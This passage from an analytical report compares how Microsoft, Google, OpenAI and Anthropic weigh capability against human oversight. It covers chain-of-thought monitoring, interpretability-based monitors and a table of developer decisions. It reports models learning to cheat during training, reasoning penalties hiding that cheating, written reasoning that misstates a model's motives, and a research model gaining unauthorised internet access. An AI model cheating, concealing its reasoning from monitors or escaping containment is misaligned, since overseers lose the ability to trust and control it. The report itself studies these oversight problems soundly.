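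Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* raised the possibility that Microsoft's approach could prove more expensive or less efficient than others. Suleyman acknowledged that this was difficult to manage. He also said Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, because future gains in performance would come from it. Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Fortune, 2025) quotes him as saying that developers should go as fast as possible without causing harm.

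Taken literally, these statements describe different rules. The essay gives avoiding harm strict priority, the Semafor interview suggests a trade-off between capability and control, and the Fortune interview describes a minimum bar. The minimum bar seems the best overall reading, since Suleyman wants to move quickly once a system is safe enough and is willing to pursue self-improving AI.

It is hard to tell how much Microsoft gave up. Until shortly before the announcement, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and limited the size of the models it could train. Suleyman expected his team to need another year or two to produce frontier models, so Microsoft had none of its own to hold back.

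Microsoft also had a commercial reason to value control. Albergotti argues that its business customers would be happy with AI of average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, although he considers Suleyman's concern about safety genuine. Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster, and says solving this will require companies and governments to coordinate.

### What Microsoft launched seven months later

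In June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) promises to "push the frontier" and describes an organisation that improves its models in repeated cycles. He expects the computing power used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years. The launch speech, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), describes intelligence as "a function of compute". In the launch announcement, Microsoft still says that AI systems must remain tools under human oversight, but most of the announcement is about performance, price and growth.

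The products fit the earlier promise better than the tone does. A person can check a transcript against the recording, for example. Most of the models do one kind of work, but the flagship is a general reasoning model, though a medium-sized one. Microsoft is also developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. Mayo will use it first, and other organisations will get it only after validation. Starting with one hospital system should make mistakes easier to find and limit how many patients they affect.

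Specialisation may also reduce performance less than Suleyman feared. He reports that a Microsoft model tuned for Excel matches GPT 5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient. If results like this are common, Microsoft can build narrower systems without losing much performance.

A new service may make oversight harder, however, because it lets customers use reinforcement learning to adapt models to their own work. If 1,000 companies do this, Microsoft's tests of the original model won't show how each adapted version behaves. Each customer would need to test its own version, including whether the training has taught it to cheat.

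Microsoft has kept part of its promise, mainly by building some specialised systems and planning a cautious release in healthcare. The launch includes no clear case of the company holding back a more capable system because people couldn't control it, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft puts oversight before benefit when the two conflict.

### Google's rule for written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google says it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning during training. This is the company's clearest decision in favour of oversight, and it cites the accidental penalty described earlier as an example of why it made it.

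Under this rule, Google may be giving up the early improvements that Baker and colleagues got from putting a little training pressure on a model's reasoning. Google can still penalise bad actions and answers, while keeping the reasoning as evidence of why a model did something.

This rule acts as a minimum standard for one part of training, because a promising result wouldn't justify an exception. It is also easier to enforce than a general promise to keep models monitorable, because engineers can inspect the training code to see whether it scores the reasoning. The accident is a good reason to do so before every run. Still, the rule removes only one cause of unreliable reasoning and doesn't stop models from gaining more control over what they write.

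OpenAI has a similar rule, which it has also broken by accident. It hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect that rule, but Pachocki adds that the company wanted to stop others from training their own models on the text. Because oversight and commercial interest both favoured hiding the reasoning, the decision shows less about OpenAI's priorities than one that went against its commercial interest would.

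Critics question how much protection such rules offer. Forlini notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what actually drives its behavior. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew about this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

### Anthropic's choice between two kinds of oversight research

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic changed the aims of its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that the team will move away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic is beginning to rely on such tools in monitors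 it already uses.

Both projects are meant to help people oversee AI, so simply putting oversight first doesn't determine which to choose. Anthropic accepted a lower chance of much deeper understanding to get partial tools sooner. This is closer to ranking by expected benefit, with extra value placed on early results.

The pace of AI progress gives some support to the decision. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times longer after 18 months. A perfect method that arrived after that might be too late for many of the systems where it mattered most, and researchers would also have to make it work on newer designs.

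A translation may be readable but wrong. As with the guardrail in the Scientist AI example, even a low rate of false alarms could leave staff investigating mostly harmless cases. A deeper understanding of the network might help them tell which translations to trust. Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic still needs other safeguards.

### The decisions side by side

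The table gives the main decisions and the version of the rule that fits each one best.

| Decision | What the developer gave up | Stated reason | Closest rule | Did the developer keep to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 superalignment promise | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then | Control of much smarter AI | Weight | No, according to Fortune's sources |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pauses | Two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest run | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Minimum bar | Yes, though it judged its own evidence |
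| OpenAI's September pause | About 11 days of work on its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Minimum bar | Yes, until it resumed on October 1 |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release | Poor results in alignment tests | Minimum bar for alignment | Yes; it released a later model in November |
| OpenAI's training without live internet | Realistic practice on the web | A series of incidents | Minimum bar for containment | Too early to tell |
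| OpenAI's automated research before mathematics | Extra progress on work that is easier to check | Urgency and staying at the frontier | Expected benefit | Yes |
| Astra's design | Some readable reasoning | None for the choice; OpenAI said the depth was within twice GPT-4's | Expected benefit, with a minimum bar for later models | Too early to tell for the bar |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | Some capability, but the amount is unclear | Keeping people in control | Minimum bar, though the essay describes strict priority | Partly |
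| Google's rule on reasoning | A possible way to improve behaviour and ability | Penalties can hide cheating without stopping it | Minimum bar for one training method | Yes, apart from a known accident |
| Anthropic's interpretability shift | Some of the chance of a complete explanation | Useful safety tools within 18 months | Expected benefit | Too early to tell |
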